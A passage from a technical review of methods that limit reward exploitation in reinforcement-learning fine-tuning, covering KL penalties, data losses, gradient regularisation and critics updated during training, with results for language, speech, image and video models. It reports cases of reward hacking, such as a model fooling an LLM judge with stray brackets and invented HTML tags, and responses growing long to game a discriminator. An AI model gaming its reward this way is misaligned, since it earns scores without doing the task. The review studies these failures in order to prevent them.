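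The developers added the term because reinforcement learning had made the model worse at tasks such as reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. PPO-ptx reduced these declines on every dataset, and on HellaSwag the model outperformed the original GPT-3. It still lagged behind on translation and two reading tests. Raising *β* instead of adding the term lowered the reward substantially and never fully restored the reading scores, and using the original GPT-3 as the reference model gave similar results. This may be because the KL penalty covers only the prompts used in reinforcement learning, while the pretraining text covers many other subjects.

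Adding the pretraining term hardly changed people's preferences. The experiment therefore shows that a supervised loss can preserve abilities that the reward doesn't measure, but not that it reduces exploitation of the reward model. *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) reports using the same technique on another model and finding that the KL penalty was enough to protect common-sense knowledge and reading comprehension, though not necessarily code or mathematics. Too much weight on the pretraining term hindered learning from the reward, while too little had almost no effect.

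DPO allows a more direct comparison, because its training data include a preferred response to each prompt. It rearranges the formula for the optimal model so that the reward becomes *β* × ln(*π*(*y*)/*π*ᵣ(*y*)) plus a constant. Training widens the gap in this implied reward between the preferred and the rejected response. The loss depends only on the gap, so the probabilities of both responses can fall as long as the rejected response's falls by a larger factor.

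Liu, Lu and colleagues illustrate the problem with three possible responses. The only training example is that A is better than B.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Reference model | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| One optimal solution for DPO | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| DPO with a supervised loss on A | 100% | 0% | 0% |

DPO's loss is at its minimum once the rejected response, B, has zero probability, however much probability goes to C, the worst response. Adding −ln *π*(A) to the loss penalizes moving probability from the preferred response, A, to C. Changing *β* doesn't solve the problem, because in DPO it affects how strongly each training example counts, but not the direction in which it pushes the model.

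The same researchers argue that the supervised loss acts as a regulariser against an adversary. They consider choosing the language model that does best under the least favourable reward model that still fits the preference data reasonably well. Such a reward model gives low scores to responses that the data don't cover, so the language model gains nothing by producing them. Under certain conditions, this problem has the same solution as DPO with a supervised loss.

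They also proved that the shortfall in true reward, compared with any model that the data cover well, shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of comparisons. The proof assumes that the true reward is one of the candidate reward functions. The bound also contains the factor (1 + e^*R*)², where *R* is the range of the reward. This factor is about 22,000 for *R* = 5, so the bound is more useful for showing the trend than for estimating the error in any real model.

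In practice the gains were modest. GPT-4 preferred the new method to DPO in 56% of comparisons for one model and 54% for another, with 150 comparisons each. Either result could be due to chance, but the method also did slightly better with both models on two standard chat benchmarks. The probability of the preferred responses fell much less during training than with DPO, but this is weaker evidence because the extra loss directly rewards keeping that probability high.

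A supervised loss also lacks the main strength of squared error. If a model moves 0.1% of its probability from a good response to a terrible one, −ln *π*(*y*) for the good response rises by only about 0.001, however bad the terrible one is. Adding this loss to a heavy-tailed reward would therefore do little to prevent the exploitation that Kwa and colleagues describe.

### When the penalty helps

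Whether a KL penalty helps depends largely on the reward. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of reward: a reward model trained on preferences from GPT-4.1 Nano, a small commercial model; a language model that judged answers to school maths problems; and a rule that checked the maths answers and their format.

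The table also includes gradient regularisation, their alternative to the penalty. The reward model figures are win rates against a set of reference responses, judged by GPT-4.1 Nano. The other figures are accuracy on the maths test.

| Reward | Model size (parameters) | Before training | No restraint | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
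| Reward model | 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Reward model | 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Language-model judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language-model judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Rule | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

The penalty helped in all five cases with a learned critic. In the reward-model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues stopped every run early, and the penalty still beat training without restraint, so it added a benefit there beyond early stopping. Gao and colleagues got a different result, which they warned might depend on the training settings. Ackermann and colleagues also searched for the best penalty strength for each model, which makes the penalty look more effective than it would with a strength chosen in advance.

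The judge failed in much the same way as PESQ. The model learned to fool it with extra brackets and invented HTML tags, even though the judge received the correct answer along with the model's response. Without any restraint, the larger model was far less accurate after training than before.

When the reward came from a rule that compares the final answer with the correct one, the KL penalty did not help the larger model and harmed the smaller one. Such a rule already works somewhat like a fidelity loss, so staying close to the original model has less value. Some exploitation was still possible. Without the penalty, the smaller model over-optimized the formatting reward, which was easier to earn.

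Many developers now leave out the penalty when training on rules. Ackermann and colleagues list the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams among them, while the Kimi team kept it for stability. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) reports that removing the penalty changed the standard method's average accuracy on reasoning tasks only slightly, from 53.4% to 54.0%. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) describes a science and maths model whose developers left out the penalty because the reference model didn't fit in their two GPUs' memory.

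Some KL penalties limit the size of each update rather than keep the model close to a fixed starting point. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) tested one that measured distance from the recent copy of the model that had generated the training responses. Without this penalty, GRPO, a standard algorithm, collapsed when rewards were rare, and its errors rose during training. This result supports limiting the size of updates, but it isn't evidence that keeping a model close to a fixed starting point prevents reward exploitation.

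*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL control "a last-resort hedge" against a faulty reward. The KL penalty limits the damage by restricting how far the model can move, but the model still maximises the same faulty reward. The paper recommends correcting the reward instead.

### Alternatives to a fixed KL penalty

Developers can also periodically reset the reference model to the current model and continue training. In theory, two rounds of this multiply each response's probability by exp(reward / *β*) twice, which is the same as halving *β*. Ackermann and colleagues found that resets worked better than this suggests. On a summarisation task, resets raised the win rate of a model with 1 billion parameters from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no fixed *β* that they tried matched this. Resets gave large gains for two other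 models but none for a fourth, which went from 82.5% to 82.0%. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) also combines a KL penalty with resets, to keep long training runs stable.

Ackermann and colleagues' explanation is that exploits tend to lie on sharp peaks of the reward, where a small change to the model makes the score collapse. Longer training between resets tends to move the model to flatter areas, where their reward model was also more accurate. Gradient regularisation moves the model towards flatter areas directly by penalising the squared length of the reward's gradient. It performed best in every row of the table above. It would not help with a reward model that was wrong over a broad, flat area, and the supporting theory assumes continuous outputs, but text is discrete.

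Other methods measure distance differently. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) proposes a penalty inside the reward model's compressed representation of the responses. This lets the language model change its wording more freely but discourages responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. *A Unified Framework for Rethinking Policy Divergence Measures in GRPO* (2026) compares ways of limiting the size of individual updates, which the penalty in *Target Policy Optimization* also does. One of these methods blocks a change if its KL divergence exceeds a threshold.

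The chi-squared divergence is a stricter measure of distance from the reference model:

chi-squared = sum over all responses *y* of *π*(*y*)² / *π*ᵣ(*y*) − 1

In the example with a reward of 10⁶, the chi-squared divergence is (10⁻³)² / 10⁻¹², or about a million, compared with 0.02 for KL. With *β* = 0.01, the penalty would be about 10,000, which exceeds the gain of 1,000. *Correlated Proxies*, the source of the traffic example in the introduction, recommends a version of the chi-squared divergence and reports that it prevented reward hacking better than KL in several settings, including RLHF.

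This strictness also applies to good responses. If the reference model finds the right answer to a hard problem only once in a million attempts, increasing its probability to one half raises KL by 6.2 nats but chi-squared by 250,000. Chi-squared also does not protect against every heavy-tailed reward, since it guarantees a limit on the gain only if the reward has finite variance under the reference model.

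## Data losses used in place of a KL penalty

How well a KL penalty works depends on its reference model. ClariCodec, a speech codec, had no reference model with meaningful probabilities. DDRL, a training method for video generators, had one, but the paper concludes that it was unreliable on unfamiliar outputs. Both methods replace the penalty with a loss on real data. ClariCodec's loss compares each decoded recording with its original, while DDRL keeps the generator's ordinary training loss on a dataset and never compares a generated video with a correct one.

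### ClariCodec

In *Optimising Neural Speech Codecs for 300 bps Communication Using Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built ClariCodec for satellite and underwater links, where getting the words across matters most. It sends 300 bits per second (12.5 frames of 24 bits), just over a quarter of Mimi's rate. After training it on the usual three codec losses, they froze everything except the encoder, which they tuned with reinforcement learning.

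For each recording, the encoder samples 16 different codes, and the frozen decoder turns them back into speech. A speech recogniser transcribes both the decoded speech and the original. The reward is higher when fewer words differ between the two transcripts, so training raises the probability of codes that preserve more words.

The sampling explains why the researchers found no suitable reference for a KL penalty. In the first stage, the codec rounded each encoder value to the nearest of eight levels. This gives the nearest level a probability of 100% and the others zero, so the penalty would become infinite as soon as the encoder chose another level. The researchers could have converted distances into probabilities, but the result would have depended on a temperature setting and not on anything the codec had learned. For example, if the encoder's value is 0.3 and the only levels are 0 and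 1, one temperature gives level 1 a probability of 40%, and a temperature ten times lower gives it 1.8%. A model that always chose level 1 would have a KL divergence of 0.9 nats in the first case and 4.0 in the second, although the codec is the same.

They therefore used the absolute error between the spectrograms of the decoded speech and the original, with a weight of 1 against 10 for the reward. Removing this loss made little difference:

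| Version | Word error rate | PESQ | UTMOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.64% | 1.88 | 4.12 |
| Reward only | 3.54% | 1.83 | 4.15 |
| Reward and spectrogram loss | 3.55% | 1.87 | 4.16 |

The reward alone lowered PESQ by 0.05 points, and adding the spectrogram loss recovered 0.04 points. A difference this small could come from chance variation between training runs. Speaker similarity was 0.50 in all three cases. The choice of reward had a larger effect. When Wang and colleagues based the reward on wrong phonemes (speech sounds) instead of wrong words, PESQ fell to 1.79, apparently with the spectrogram loss still in place.

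The frozen decoder already limited the damage that tuning could do. The encoder could still output a misleading code, but the decoder couldn't learn to produce clicks or high-pitched tones like the PESQetarian's. The peak learning rate was also a hundred times lower during tuning than in the first stage. The reward compares the decoded words with the original's, so it is already partly a fidelity loss. This experiment therefore can't show how well a spectrogram loss would limit the damage from optimizing a critic in a less constrained setup.

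The gain in intelligibility looks real. The word error rates above come from a different recogniser than the one in the reward. Another run used this evaluation recogniser as the reward too, and the rate was 3.52%, barely better than the 3.55% with separate recognisers. If the codec had mostly learned one recogniser's quirks, training directly on the evaluation recogniser should have helped much more. Errors also fell from 13.3% to 10.4% on harder recordings, and from 4.44% to 3.82% on a dataset with a different speaker.

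Listeners' average rating rose from 3.98 to 4.06, based on about 100 ratings per version. They did not rate the version trained on the reward alone. They rated another codec higher than the original recordings (4.52 versus 4.19), so the ratings probably measure how pleasant the speech sounded more than how faithful it was to the original.

### Forward and reverse KL

KL divergence has two directions. The usual RLHF penalty is the reverse KL, which averages over the trained model's own outputs and so needs the reference model's probability for each of them, however strange. The forward KL swaps the trained model *π* and the reference model *π*ᵣ:

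forward KL = sum over all outputs *y* of *π*ᵣ(*y*) × ln(*π*ᵣ(*y*) / *π*(*y*))

The forward KL averages over the reference model's outputs rather than the trained model's. If a dataset replaces the reference model, minimising the forward KL means making the data as likely as possible, which is what ordinary generative training does.

To see the strengths and weaknesses of each direction, suppose that a strange, high-scoring kind of video never occurs in the data, and that reinforcement learning has raised its share of the model's output to 10%. The other videos keep their relative proportions.

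| Reference model's probability for the strange videos | Reverse KL from the reference model | Forward KL from the data |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million (accurate) | 1.06 nats | 0.11 nats |
| 5% (far too high) | 0.02 nats | 0.11 nats |

With an accurate reference model, the reverse KL penalises the strange videos ten times as much as the forward KL does. If the reference model greatly overestimates the probability of these videos, the reverse KL almost disappears. The forward KL doesn't change because it never uses that estimate.

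*Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) argues for DDRL on the grounds that diffusion models often resemble the second case. The usual penalty adds up the squared differences between the trained model's noise predictions and the reference model's, at the half-finished videos that the trained model produces. The reference model learned from noisy versions of real videos. As the reward pulls the trained model towards half-finished videos unlike any of these, the reference model's predictions become little better than guesses, so a small difference from them is not good evidence that the trained model's videos still resemble real ones.

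To test this, Ye and colleagues trained a video generator with a KL weight of 0.1, ten times the value in their main comparison. The divergence stopped rising around the middle of training, but unrealistic noise textures appeared in videos from a later checkpoint.

This shows that a steady KL divergence doesn't guarantee steady quality. It is weaker evidence that the reference model was at fault, because a stable divergence can still be large. If nearly every video has a texture that the reference model produces with probability *r*, the divergence is at least −ln *r*. A divergence of 20 nats would allow a texture that the reference model produces only once in about 500 million videos.

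### How DDRL works

DDRL trains on two sets of videos at once. It adds noise to a video from the dataset and trains the model to predict that noise, as in ordinary diffusion training. It also generates eight videos from the same prompt, scores them with the reward model, and makes the better ones more likely:

DDRL loss = noise-prediction error on the dataset − advantage × log-probability of the generated video

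The advantage is the difference between the video's reward and the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation and by *β*. A smaller *β* therefore gives the reward more weight. Developers can use real data or generate the dataset with the original model before tuning. Either way, they don't need to keep a reference model in memory during training.

Ye and colleagues proved that a closely related objective has the same optimum as a KL-penalized objective, with the data distribution in place of the reference model. The optimal model never produces outputs absent from the data, but it still exploits the critic's errors on outputs that are present.

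The proof requires the objective to transform the reward into −exp(−(reward − *c*)/*β*), where *c* is a kind of average reward. This quantity never exceeds zero, so even an enormous reward brings a limited gain. The practical algorithm leaves out the transform to keep reward scales comparable with other methods, so the theorem's protection no longer holds.

Suppose that every output in the data has the same reward, and that an output outside the data scores *R* × *β* higher. The best model never produces that output with the transform, but with the plain reward it does so with probability 1 − 1/*R* whenever *R* is greater than 1. A lead of 2*β* makes it half of all outputs, and a lead of 10*β* makes it 90%. The real algorithm also rescales rewards within each group and drops the weights on the noise-prediction error, so this formula doesn't describe it exactly either. Experiments are therefore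 needed to determine whether DDRL prevents exploitation.

### What viewers preferred

Ye and colleagues tuned the 2-billion- and 14-billion-parameter versions of NVIDIA's video generator Cosmos2.5. They compared DDRL with Flow-GRPO, which uses a reverse KL penalty, and with DanceGRPO, which doesn't. DanceGRPO instead starts every video for a prompt from the same random noise. One reward was VideoAlign, a model that scores visual quality, motion and agreement with the prompt.

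After 256 rounds of training, DDRL won 32% of votes against the untuned model and lost 16%, with the rest ties. DanceGRPO and two versions of Flow-GRPO each won at most 8% and lost between 32% and 84%, even though DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO had raised the reward. DDRL avoided the reward exploitation seen in these other methods.

For the main comparison, the researchers stopped training after 128 rounds and averaged each model's parameters over training, which reduced the exploitation. The table shows text-to-video results with VideoAlign as the reward. DDRL's lead is the percentage of votes it won minus the percentage it lost.

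| Model size | Method | Reward | DDRL's lead in votes (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | Untuned | 0.408 | 22.9 |
| 2 billion | DanceGRPO | 0.715 | 10.5 |
| 2 billion | Flow-GRPO | 0.408 | 6.7 |
| 2 billion | DDRL | 0.604 | – |
| 14 billion | Untuned | 0.359 | 8.4 |
| 14 billion | DanceGRPO | 0.494 | 4.9 |
| 14 billion | Flow-GRPO | 0.476 | 6.7 |
| 14 billion | DDRL | 0.555 | – |

The full study also covered a second reward and videos that start from a given image. DDRL led in all 24 comparisons, by 3.1 to 10.5 points over DanceGRPO and 4.2 to 13.0 over Flow-GRPO. With roughly 400 votes per comparison, the smallest leads could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain why DDRL led in every comparison.

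The 15 voters weren't told which method had made which video, but about half of them had co-written the paper and may have recognised the over-coloured look they associate with DanceGRPO.

The shorter runs are also weaker evidence that the other methods did harm. In seven of the eight settings, DanceGRPO trailed DDRL by less than the untuned model did, so it may have improved the videos overall, though by less than DDRL did. But an average reward can obscure a drop in one of its scores. On the smaller model, DanceGRPO's score for agreement with the prompt fell from 1.69 to 1.50 while its visual and motion scores rose. DDRL raised all three scores, as did Flow-GRPO on the larger model.

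The experiments didn't include DDRL without its data loss, or the data loss without the reward, so some of DDRL's lead over the untuned model could come from extra training on good videos. That extra training is less likely to explain the whole lead, because the untuned model had already trained on the same dataset.

### The case for KL penalties in image generators

In *PRDP*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024) reported an early result in favour of a KL penalty. They tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion on an aesthetic score that ignores the prompt, using the names of 45 animals as prompts. DDPO, a reinforcement-learning method without a KL penalty, ended up producing similar pictures for every animal. PRDP, whose objective includes the penalty, improved the pictures and kept the right animals in them.

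PRDP generates two images for the same prompt and trains the model to satisfy:

ln(*π*(*y*₁) / *π*ᵣ(*y*₁)) − ln(*π*(*y*₂) / *π*ᵣ(*y*₂)) = (reward of *y*₁ − reward of *y*₂) / *β*

A model that satisfies this for every pair is the optimum of the KL-penalised objective. As in DPO, taking the difference cancels a constant in the formula for the optimum that would be impractical to compute. PRDP and DDPO are different algorithms, so comparing them doesn't isolate the penalty's effect. The penalty also wasn't enough to keep training stable. When Deng and colleagues removed PRDP's limit on the size of each update, the images soon turned into meaningless noise. They also mention another group that stabilised training by adding the original diffusion loss, so the idea behind DDRL predates DDRL.

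*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison, listing Flow-GRPO results with and without the KL penalty at the same reward. The reward was GenEval, which checks whether a picture has the requested objects, colours, numbers and positions. The other three scores were not used in training.

| Version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 | GenEval | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | PickScore |
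|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.63 | 5.39 | 0.87 | 22.34 |
| Tuned without KL | 0.95 | 4.93 | 0.44 | 21.16 |
| Tuned with KL | 0.95 | 5.25 | 1.03 | 22.37 |

The two tuned versions follow instructions equally well by this measure, but only the one without the KL penalty lost a lot of quality on the other measures. So the penalty had more effect here than stopping training early would have. This differs from what Gao and colleagues found with language models, where a KL penalty gave no better quality for the same divergence. The evidence here comes from automatic scores, not human judges.

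The KL penalty can also prevent useful learning. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes applying it only to images whose rewards look suspicious. The method ranks each batch of images by the training reward and by two other scorers, then penalises images that rank much higher on the training reward than on the others, because their scores may be errors. This affected about 10% of images. GARDO also periodically resets the reference model and gives a larger reward to good images that differ from the others for the same prompt.

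The table gives results on two tasks, drawing legible text and following GenEval's instructions. HPSv3 predicts human preference and was not used in training.

| Restraint | Text accuracy | HPSv3, text task | GenEval | HPSv3, GenEval task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| No KL | 0.92 | 8.32 | 0.94 | 6.91 |
| KL on every image | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| KL on suspicious images, with resets | 0.91 | 9.22 | 0.95 | 8.61 |
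| The same, with the diversity bonus | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

In He and colleagues' experiments, applying the KL penalty to about 10% of images recovered much of the lost quality with almost no loss of reward. Without the diversity bonus, however, HPSv3 stayed below the untuned model's score on both tasks, so the results don't fully support their claim that this selective penalty is enough to prevent reward hacking. Applying KL to every image preserved HPSv3 best, partly because the model had learned less after the same number of steps.

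A KL penalty can greatly limit what a model learns. A model trained to draw one to nine objects and then asked for ten succeeded 9% of the time with a KL weight of 0.04, 28% with no KL, and 38% with GARDO. Selective KL also relies on other scorers to flag suspicious images, so it will miss images on which those scorers share the training reward's error.

### Comparisons at equal reward

Exploitation tends to grow as the reward rises, so a fair test compares restraints at the same reward. Passaro, Lee and colleagues did this for several strengths of KL penalty in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (October 2026). They trained each version three times and tested the first checkpoint to reach a chosen reward. The table gives their results at a text accuracy of 0.96. Drift is the distance between the statistics of the tuned and untuned models'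 images, and diversity measures how much images for the same prompt differ.

| Restraint | Drift (lower is better) | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| KL weight 2 | 219.1 | 0.128 |
| KL weight 4 | 138.0 | 0.185 |
| KL weight 5 | 136.8 | 0.192 |
| KL weight 6 | Did not reach 0.96 in every run | – |
| KL weight 4 and a sample-based reward | 124.9 | 0.197 |

A stronger KL penalty reduced drift by more than a third at the same reward, but raising the weight from 4 to 5 reduced it only slightly more. At a weight of 6, the model no longer reliably reached the target reward.

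The sample-based reward in the last row is higher for images that are close to the untuned model's images and far from the tuned model's other images for the same prompt. Like DDRL with generated data, it uses the untuned model's samples rather than its probabilities. Adding this reward improved on the best KL-only version in both columns. But drift measures distance from the untuned model, not quality, so a model that fixed one of the untuned model's faults would also drift.

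Passaro and colleagues discuss DDRL, but their main comparison has no version with a data loss. *iADD* (Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues, 2026), another October paper, also compares some methods at matched reward, but its main experiments include neither a data loss nor an explicit KL penalty. It restrains the model by tuning only a few of the denoising steps at first. At similar reward levels, this preserved more diversity than tuning all of them.

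The closest test of a data loss against a KL penalty is an image experiment by Ye and colleagues. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 to draw legible text and chose checkpoints with similar accuracy. They used images from the untuned model for DDRL's data loss, so better data can't explain the result.

| Method | Text accuracy | ImageReward | DDRL's lead in votes (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.566 | 1.13 | – |
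| DanceGRPO (no KL) | 0.846 | 0.80 | 53.0 |
| Flow-GRPO (KL) | 0.845 | 1.03 | 22.1 |
| DDRL (data loss) | 0.823 | 1.14 | – |

Voters clearly preferred DDRL to Flow-GRPO, whose pictures tended to become simpler, with large captions in the middle. The example images used in the data loss often had misspelt text, but DDRL still learned to spell. The reward corrected the lettering, and the data loss preserved the backgrounds.

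DDRL's reward, text accuracy, was 0.022 lower, so some of its advantage may come from weaker optimisation of the reward. The experiment also tested only one KL setting, and Passaro and colleagues found that the setting matters a great deal. In the video study, one comparison on the larger model came closer to equal reward, with 0.134 for DDRL and 0.128 for Flow-GRPO on videos that start from an image. DDRL led that comparison by 11.6 points. These results favour the data loss, but a firm conclusion would require testing a range of weights for both restraints and having outside judges compare them at equal reward.

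### What each kind of anchor can detect

ClariCodec's spectrogram loss and DDRL's data loss both use real data, but they detect different failures. If a codec turns "fifteen" into "fifty" in a natural voice, the spectrogram loss rises, though perhaps only slightly, because it compares the result with the original. A loss that measured only the likelihood of natural speech would barely change, because "fifty" is also natural speech. DDRL's loss uses each training video's prompt, so it discourages the model from ignoring prompts in general, but it doesn't check whether a newly generated video matches its own prompt.

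| Failure | Each output compared with its correct answer | Loss on a dataset | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plausible but wrong detail | Loss rises, often only slightly | Little change | Rises if the reference model rarely makes the same error |
| Noise texture in most outputs | Loss rises | Loss rises, because clean outputs become less likely | Rises if the reference model rarely produces the texture |
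| A fault that the reference model already has | Loss rises | Loss rises if the data lack the fault | No change |
| One terrible output in a thousand | Loss grows with the damage | Almost no change | Often a small change |

The last row matters most for critics that occasionally give extreme scores. Like the supervised losses used with language models, DDRL's data loss barely rises when the model produces a disastrous output on rare occasions. Only comparing outputs with the correct answer avoids this weakness. But most video prompts have no single correct answer, so developers must rely on a dataset, a reference model or both.

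DDRL's data loss also has a weakness, because it is computed only on noisy versions of videos in the dataset. The KL penalty is computed on the half-finished videos that the model produces, but it relies on a reference model that may be wrong about them. The data loss instead compares the model's prediction with the correct answer, which the developers know because they added the noise themselves. Before the model can produce a half-finished video unlike the noisy dataset videos, it must make a wrong prediction on one that resembles them, and such errors raise the data loss. However, the first error can be small, and the data loss doesn't cover the steps that follow.

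The same loss can help detect reward hacking when a model is trained with some other restraint. Ye and colleagues found that once a tuned model's noise-prediction error on the dataset rose by more than 10%, most of its outputs showed signs of reward hacking. The loss is less useful as a warning for DDRL, because training directly keeps that error low.

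## Critics that are updated during training

A KL penalty and DDRL's data loss both restrain the model but leave the critic unchanged. Developers can also keep correcting the critic during training, as they do with the discriminators in super-resolution and codecs. But in RLHF, they typically train the reward model once and then freeze it, as Chi, Wu and colleagues note in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025).

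ESRGAN, HiFiC and EnCodec combined a fidelity loss with a critic that was updated during training, while the clearest cases of exploitation involved fixed scorers such as CLIPIQA, PESQ and DNSMOS. Some of the protection credited to fidelity losses may therefore come from updating the critic.

### How an update closes an exploit

If a discriminator trains on equal numbers of real examples and model outputs, its ideal score for a type of output is:

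score = share among real examples / (share among real examples + share among the model's outputs)

Suppose 1% of real responses are very long, but only 0.1% of the model's are. Length is then good evidence that a response is real, so the critic scores long responses highly and training makes them more common.

| Share of the model's responses that are very long | Score of a long response, frozen discriminator | Score of a long response, updated discriminator |
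|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 1% | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.91 | 0.02 |

The frozen discriminator's score was correct for the outputs it was trained on, but it keeps rewarding length no matter how common long responses become. The updated discriminator begins to penalise length once the model's share passes 1%. At a share of 50%, a shorter response scores 0.66, so the model can score higher by returning to shorter responses.

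The discriminator needs the real examples to learn that 1% is the right share. But however much it is updated, comparing outputs with real examples won't help it detect a wrong digit that looks as real as the right one.

### Frozen and updated discriminators compared

The cleanest comparison is in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026), which tuned a language model with 3 billion parameters to respond more like GPT-5.1. The discriminator received only eight numbers for each response: ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness, the proportions of five topics, and its length. Both versions compared started from a model already trained on GPT-5.1's responses, and both used a KL penalty.

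With a frozen discriminator, the model's average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although GPT-5.1's responses averaged 532. By the end, the discriminator scored a GPT-5.1 response above one of the model's only about 8% of the time. When the discriminator was updated during training, the average length rose only from 553 to 648 tokens. The table gives win rates against the original model, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge.

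| Discriminator's inputs | Frozen | Updated |
|---|---|---|
| All eight features | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| All except length | 83.7% | 84.6% |

Training against the frozen discriminator made the model much worse than it was before this stage, when its win rate was 79.0%. When the length feature was removed, updating the discriminator made little difference. Updating therefore helped about as much as knowing in advance which feature the model would exploit and removing it. Developers can't remove a feature this way from a neural critic, which has no explicit list of features like this discriminator's eight.

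Chi and colleagues used a neural discriminator to train smaller models to imitate GPT-5-Chat. When the discriminator was frozen, the model began to exploit it after about 300 steps and wrote responses of up to 1,300 tokens. Training stayed stable for thousands of steps when the discriminator was updated as well. The two discriminators had different training schedules before this stage, so the updates may not explain the whole difference.

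Neither study used a fidelity loss at this stage, so updating the critic can stop some exploits without a fidelity loss. The speech results support this. Listeners disliked the model with the heaviest PESQ weight even though it had fidelity losses, while Mimi improved when it was trained without its reconstruction loss and its discriminators kept learning. Fidelity losses probably get too much credit for preventing odd textures and sounds, which a discriminator can learn to recognise. They matter more for preserving the right face or word. A direct test would be to freeze the discriminator in a system such as ESRGAN or EnCodec and keep the fidelity losses.

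### How updating can fail

A discriminator that learns too quickly recognises every output as the model's and gives them all similarly low scores, which don't show which changes would help. One that learns too slowly gives poor guidance. Chi and colleagues trained both networks on GPT-5-Chat's responses before the adversarial stage, then tried omitting this preparation for each network in turn. The model's average score, as judged by GPT-4o, fell from 50.8 to 49.7 without the model's preparation and to 49.0 without the discriminator's. A model trained only to imitate GPT-5-Chat's responses scored 49.2, so adversarial training with an unprepared discriminator brought no improvement over imitation.

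A discriminator can also lose its ability to detect an earlier exploit. Suppose the model stops producing long responses and switches to a second exploit. If the discriminator now trains only on the newest outputs, which no longer include long fakes, its score for long responses rises again, and the model can return to them. *Right in the Right Way* (2026), which pairs a discriminator with an automatic answer checker, calls this cycling a common failure and keeps a store of recent outputs to prevent it.

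In the example above, suppose that half of the discriminator's fakes are old outputs, of which 50% are very long, and the other half are new outputs, none of which are long. A long response then scores only 0.04, so the old exploit still doesn't work. But the discriminator now penalizes long responses even though the model produces too few of them. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) therefore treats the choice of past outputs as a separate research question.

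*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studies repeated retraining of reward models on new feedback. Exploitation tended to decrease with each round, though the gains diminished. Restarting the language model from its original version each round was reliable. Models started from other points often failed to recover from early exploitation, even after the reward model was retrained.

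Finally, updating a critic can correct only the errors that its training data reveal. This is why MetricGAN's discriminator kept PESQ's mistakes and SEMamba's discriminator predicted PESQ poorly on unfamiliar recordings.

Some methods also update a critic that doesn't set the reward. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026), the critic keeps learning to predict the final reward from a half-finished image, but the reward stays fixed. The image generator still exploited the reward by leaving out backgrounds. A KL penalty slowed this down, but at similar rewards, images made with and without the penalty had similar faults, unlike in the Flow-GRPO comparison. Adding a human-preference reward delayed the problem but didn't end it.

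*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a model and an updated critic can converge on a new exploit together, and recommends basing the updates on outside evidence.

### Cooper's correct answers

In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) updated their reward model using maths answers that a program had checked. The model estimates whether a language model's response is right, given the question and the correct answer. They trained language models against the reward model with and without updating it.

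When the reward model was kept fixed, the training reward jumped to nearly 1.0 around step 120, while accuracy on MATH500, a set of maths problems, fell from 58% to below 52%. When the reward model was updated during training, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy reached 58.05%. The table gives the final MATH500 results for both language models in the study.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
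|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.63% | 29.58% |
| Fixed reward model | 29.70% | 20.70% |
| Checking program only | 57.55% | 34.20% |
| Updated reward model (Cooper) | 58.05% | 34.88% |

The final figure for the fixed reward model on Qwen is far below 52%, which suggests accuracy kept falling after the initial drop. The model still exploited the critic even though the critic was given the correct answer, as also happened with PESQ and the maths judge that Ackermann and colleagues tested.

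Each update to the reward model needs a correct response and an incorrect one. The checking program picks one of the language model's own correct responses. Another copy of the language model rewrites it to reach a wrong answer, and the program confirms that the answer is wrong. The reward model then learns to score the original above the rewrite.

The program is well suited to supplying correct examples because, in a test on maths responses, 96% of those it accepted were correct (345 of 360). Using it to judge every response would be harsh, since it accepted only 63% of the correct ones (345 of 549).

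Besides reinforcing what the reward model has learned about right answers, these examples probably teach it to ignore phrases that the language model has found to raise its score. Such a phrase may appear in both the correct response and the rewrite, so the reward model learns that it doesn't separate right from wrong. But if the language model stops producing any correct responses to a question, Cooper has no pair to train on and skips the update. Updates therefore have to start before the exploit displaces the correct responses.

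Cooper beat training with the checking program alone by only about half a percentage point, so its main achievement was making a learned critic safe to train against. Hong and colleagues did not test updates without checked answers, so it is unclear whether updating alone would have worked. The method also needs a checker, so it can't be used for most open-ended writing.

### CORE's real videos

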